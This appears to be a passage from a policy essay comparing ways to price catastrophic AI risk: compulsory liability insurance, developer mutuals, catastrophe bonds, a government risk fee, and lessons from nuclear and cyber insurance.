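Developers would have to buy insurance for this liability. A company that expects to go bankrupt in a disaster has little reason to insure the victims voluntarily. Compulsory insurance turns a distant loss that managers might ignore into an annual premium. Trout also worries about a winner's curse, in which the developer that most underestimates the danger moves fastest. An insurer with its own money at stake is less likely to share that developer's optimism.

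The cap is the weak point if the price is meant to include all the harm. If the $5 trillion disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected harm is $50 billion a year, but the pure premium for $200 billion of cover is $2 billion. The developer would not pay for the other $48 billion. Trout defends the cap on the grounds that bankruptcy limits liability anyway and that premiums would be prohibitive without a legal cap.

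The system depends on the insurer knowing how the developer tests its models, how well its safeguards work and how often they fail. Nuclear insurers get this kind of information by sending engineers to inspect plants, and they adjust the premium based on what the engineers find. An AI insurer could write a right to inspect into its contract without a disclosure law. But the law would have to require developers to buy insurance, because a developer that didn't want to be inspected could otherwise go without it. Even then, the public wouldn't automatically see what the insurer learned.

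*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts that there would still be legal disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" and how much cover incidents of different severity should have. It is usually clear when a reactor has released radiation, but much less clear whether a model "caused" an attack if a criminal used it for part of the planning.

### When insurance makes companies safer

Insurance can also make companies more careless, because somebody else pays for their mistakes. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only if insurers' inspections, conditions and safety research outweigh this added carelessness. He thinks it is most promising for catastrophes that mainly hurt people other than customers. Customers who might be hurt by a product can refuse to buy it, so the company already has a reason to make it safe for them.

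An insurer that could lose a large sum on one client has more reason to inspect that client thoroughly, and the evidence from pollution fits this fairly well. In the studies Trout cites, insurance sometimes seemed to make companies less careful about small, frequent pollution but seemed to reduce harm from oil spills and leaking storage tanks. People in the industry told him that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention.

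Trout also changed his mind about why AI developers need insurance. His 2024 proposal relied heavily on the argument that they couldn't pay for a catastrophe. A year later, he estimated that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of commercial cover, and concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay that much themselves. He thought many smaller developers couldn't, and was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic has since raised enough money to do so. For the biggest developers, $20 billion of insurance would add little to what victims could collect, and its main benefit would be the insurer's scrutiny.

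He warns against requiring many companies to each buy about $100 million of cover for all sorts of AI harm, from any insurer and with any exclusions the insurer chooses. He would rather make a few major developers buy much more cover for catastrophes alone. His preferred law would bar a developer from using an insurer it wholly owns, and would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers.

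In a mutual, each developer would help pay for the others' disasters, so it would have a reason to check how careful they were. Its staff would also understand the technology. US nuclear companies have a mutual whose members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares advice. When one company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute passed them to the company's board and the government's regulator, and the chief executive lost his job.

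In 1975, Congress made reactor owners share the cost of one another's accidents, but according to Trout they didn't form a mutual or an effective body to police themselves until after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Shared liability for a future accident apparently wasn't enough to make them act sooner. Trout thinks compulsory premiums, paid in advance, could make AI developers act before they have a comparable accident.

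A mutual of five AI developers would also be fragile. A disaster at one could cut the value of the other four, just when the mutual needed their money. Members might prefer lenient inspections, since each would be inspected in turn. They could demand test results from one another by contract, but as competitors they would be reluctant to share them, and might need protection from antitrust law to do so.

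Trout thinks strict liability works better with insurance than a negligence standard does. If victims have to prove negligence, an insurer can save money by helping its client avoid blame instead of preventing harm. Because courts look to industry practice when they judge negligence, a single insurer that covers every developer could even profit from keeping safety standards low.

### The insurer can go bankrupt too

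In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) argues for compulsory insurance instead of private auditors whom developers choose and pay. An auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, whereas an insurer that approves a dangerous developer has to pay the claims.

But Weil concedes that this incentive disappears for the largest disasters. An insurer with $20 billion loses the same $20 billion whether the disaster does $50 billion of harm or $5 trillion. So its premium can accurately reflect what it might have to pay and still leave out nearly all the harm, just as a share price can. Weil would make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and have the government monitor the risks that premiums leave out. A developer's contract with its insurer wouldn't produce this disclosure, because neither has much reason to publish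 the assessment.

He also wants courts to award punitive damages after near misses, large enough to reflect the catastrophe that nearly happened. If an incident had a 1-in-1,000 chance of becoming a $5 trillion disaster, the damages would be $5 billion, which a large developer could pay. The share price would then reflect some of the harm to other people that it otherwise leaves out, before anyone suffered that harm.

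Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that courts could do this well. He expects their estimates of the danger to be erratic and thinks such damages might violate the constitutional right to due process. If a second expert put the chance at 1 in 100,000, the damages would fall from $5 billion to $50 million, and without a loss record a jury would have little basis for choosing between the two estimates.

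### Bonds that lose money in a disaster

Insurers already pass some of their largest risks to investors through catastrophe bonds, which pay high interest, but investors lose some or all of their principal if a specified disaster occurs. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes similar bonds for AI.

A developer would set up a separate company to sell the bonds and hold the money in safe assets. Each year the developer would pay investors interest, much like an insurance premium. If no disaster happened before the bonds matured, investors would get their money back. If one did, some or all of the money would go toward the losses. Because the money is set aside in advance, the payout wouldn't depend on an insurer surviving the disaster.

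The contract has to define the disaster precisely, and AI Frontiers considers three kinds of trigger:

| Trigger | Advantage | Problem | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages awarded by a court | Pays for harm that a court has confirmed | Can take years | Evidence that victims can use in court |
| A measurable event, such as an AI gaining access to more than a set amount of resources | Pays quickly | May not match the harm | Reliable monitoring of the developer's systems |
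| Total AI losses across the industry | Avoids arguments over which company was to blame | Gives each developer less reason to be careful | Loss reports from many companies |

A contract could combine them, for example by setting the money aside when a measurable event occurs and releasing it once a court has assigned liability.

AI Frontiers expects hedge funds and specialist insurance funds to buy the bonds. These funds like hurricane bonds partly because a hurricane rarely moves the stock market. An AI disaster probably would, so investors could lose money on the bonds and their technology shares at once. AI Frontiers suggests that they could protect themselves by betting against technology shares.

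Investors would also want to be paid for not knowing the odds. AI Frontiers assumes an expected loss of 2% a year, plus four to six times that as compensation, for a yearly payment of 10% to 14%. At that rate, five developers each paying $10 million a year could support bonds worth $350 million to $500 million. According to AI Frontiers, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

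The bonds would trade, so the danger would have a visible price. As with option prices, though, nobody could tell how much of that price was expected loss and how much was a charge for uncertainty. AI Frontiers says that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, the danger might be greater than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might equally have stayed away because they couldn't estimate the danger.

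Bond buyers could demand a lot of information without a mandate. According to AI Frontiers, developers would have to publish technical risk figures and submit to outside audits before anyone would invest. An independent index would turn the results into a safety score, and developers with worse scores would pay more. The published figures would also help other investors. But a developer could avoid disclosure by not issuing a bond, and a developer that isn't liable for a disaster has little reason to pay for cover, so the law would probably have to require the bonds. A contract between one developer and its bondholders also couldn't supply the industry-wide loss figures.

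### Losses that only a government could cover

None of these arrangements comes close to $5 trillion:

| Source of money | Approximate maximum | Share of $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| First AI catastrophe bonds, as AI Frontiers imagines them | $500 million | 0.01% |
| Largest commercial insurance program, by Trout's estimate | $20 billion | 0.4% |
| US terrorism insurance program, per year | $100 billion | 2% |
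| Trout's example of a liability cap | $200 billion | 4% |

The terrorism program is the main US precedent for a government backstop. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism, which held up construction and grounded aircraft, according to Trout and colleagues. Congress agreed to share the losses from future attacks so that insurers would offer cover again. Trout and colleagues fear that insurers would also withdraw cover after an AI disaster. They estimate that a disaster causing only about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew.

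A government backstop can get victims paid and keep businesses running, but it can also leave more of the potential harm out of prices. The terrorism program charges insurers nothing in advance. If the government offered AI developers the same terms, taxpayers would bear part of the risk while the developers' shareholders kept the profits. Developers may already expect some such help, because a government can't credibly promise to leave victims without relief or let an essential industry collapse.

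Trout's second 2024 paper proposes a fee to address this problem. Developers would pay it to the government before training a large model, and the amount would depend on the estimated chance and cost of various disasters. The fees would help pay for safety research. US nuclear operators once paid a fee for government cover too, but it depended only on a plant's maximum power, so an owner couldn't lower it by running the plant more safely.

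To estimate the chances, the government would survey experts, including the developers, and pay a bonus for answers that were more common than the experts had predicted. For example, if the experts predict that 20% of the group will put a danger above 1%, and 35% do, those who gave that answer earn the bonus. In theory, experts maximize their expected bonus by answering honestly, as long as they believe most of the others will too. Developers have a reason to understate the danger, so the government could leave out a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee.

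Unlike most disclosure rules, Trout's survey has developers report a probability and lets them keep the details of their tests and safeguards secret. This is better for security but gives outsiders less to check. The arrangement couldn't work by contract alone, because no developer would volunteer to pay the fee.

The fee's great advantage over insurance is that it could cover even extinction, because the government collects it in advance. Trout acknowledges that the government couldn't compensate anyone in that case, so for such dangers the fee is really a tax on risk.

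The size of the tax would still depend on a guess about the yearly chance of disaster. If that chance is 1%, a tax covering the full expected harm would be $50 billion, almost three-quarters of a year's revenue for a developer that takes in $17 billion a quarter, as Anthropic recently did. If it is 0.1%, the tax would be $5 billion. The bonus gives experts a reason to report what they believe, but it can't correct a mistake that most of them share.

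### What happened with cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the main reason to doubt that insurers will use their power to demand information. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) traces the business to a 2002 California disclosure law, which required companies to tell residents when somebody had stolen their personal information. People who learned of the thefts sued, and companies bought insurance to pay for the lawsuits.

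In 2012, officials at the Department of Homeland Security hoped that insurers would improve computer security the way they had improved fire safety, by learning from claims which precautions worked and giving discounts to companies that took them. The cyber insurance market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff say it did little to improve security.

Insurers mostly sent their clients questionnaires, though they could have inspected the clients' systems in depth. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Most insurers then based the premium on the company's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security might pay the same as before. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised the insurers.

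Insurers had reasons not to inspect clients closely. A proper inspection is expensive and needs experts, and a growing insurer can lose customers to a rival that asks fewer questions. Some insurers may even have avoided collecting detailed incident reports because people suing their clients could obtain them. Many also excluded the worst disasters from coverage, such as attacks by foreign governments. In 2022, two decades after California's law, Congress required operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents to the government.

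Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same outcome for AI insurance, because AI systems change faster and are harder to assess. They would rather have governments require audits, tests and incident reports now than wait for insurers to ask for them.

Supporters of insurance answer with older examples. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, point to Underwriters' Laboratories, which insurers funded to test electrical products, and to the crash ratings that car insurers developed. (All three have ties to a company that sells services to AI insurers.) Both efforts succeeded, but fires and car crashes happen often, so insurers could see which precautions worked and earned back the cost of the research in lower claims.

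Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* is more favorable to cyber insurance, crediting nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that some insurers required it, but say those insurers struggled to make sure clients used it properly. Insurers may therefore be good at spreading simple, well-known precautions, but nobody has found such a precaution for keeping a highly capable model under control.

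Trout's 2025 paper suggests a better reply: cyber insurers had many clients, fierce competition and mostly small policies. One specialist insurer with five huge clients would have more reason to send in engineers. Nuclear insurance supports this to some extent, since it began without a record of major accidents. But nuclear plants also have a strict government regulator, so it is hard to say how much of their safety record is due to insurers. Trout concedes the skeptics' point that insurers' inspections didn't prevent Three Mile Island.

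### What insurers are doing about AI

The market is still far from having a specialist insurer for catastrophes. Most cover comes from older policies that don't mention AI. A general liability policy might pay if an AI system in a machine injured someone, and a professional policy might pay if an AI agent gave a client bad advice. Insurers have begun to exclude such claims. Trout reported in 2025 that Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to US insurers, was preparing exclusions for generative AI.

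The exclusions matter less for catastrophes, because most policies already leave out acts of war, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. Anthropic has warned investors that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe, which is consistent with this.

Some insurers sell policies written for AI. Weil reports that Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, that underwriters at Lloyd's cover losses from chatbot errors, and that some cyber insurers now cover fraud committed with deepfakes. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026), a post on the Institute for Law & AI's site, names four start-ups that help price AI risk or provide cover: Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. These policies will create a loss record for everyday AI failures, but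 they are too small and too narrow to make anyone pay for a $5 trillion disaster.

Insurers also know little about what they cover. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says insurers can't see which models their clients use, what they use them for, or whether their claimed safeguards exist. In surveys cited by Trout and colleagues, nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their clients managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing AI agents.

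An insurer could fix part of this by making inspection a condition of coverage. But each insurer would learn only about its own clients, and the first sign of a common flaw might appear at another insurer's client. The pooled reports that Trout and colleagues propose would help. The group, which includes people from several insurers, also wants governments to make companies disclose severe AI incidents, as the SEC does for cyberattacks.
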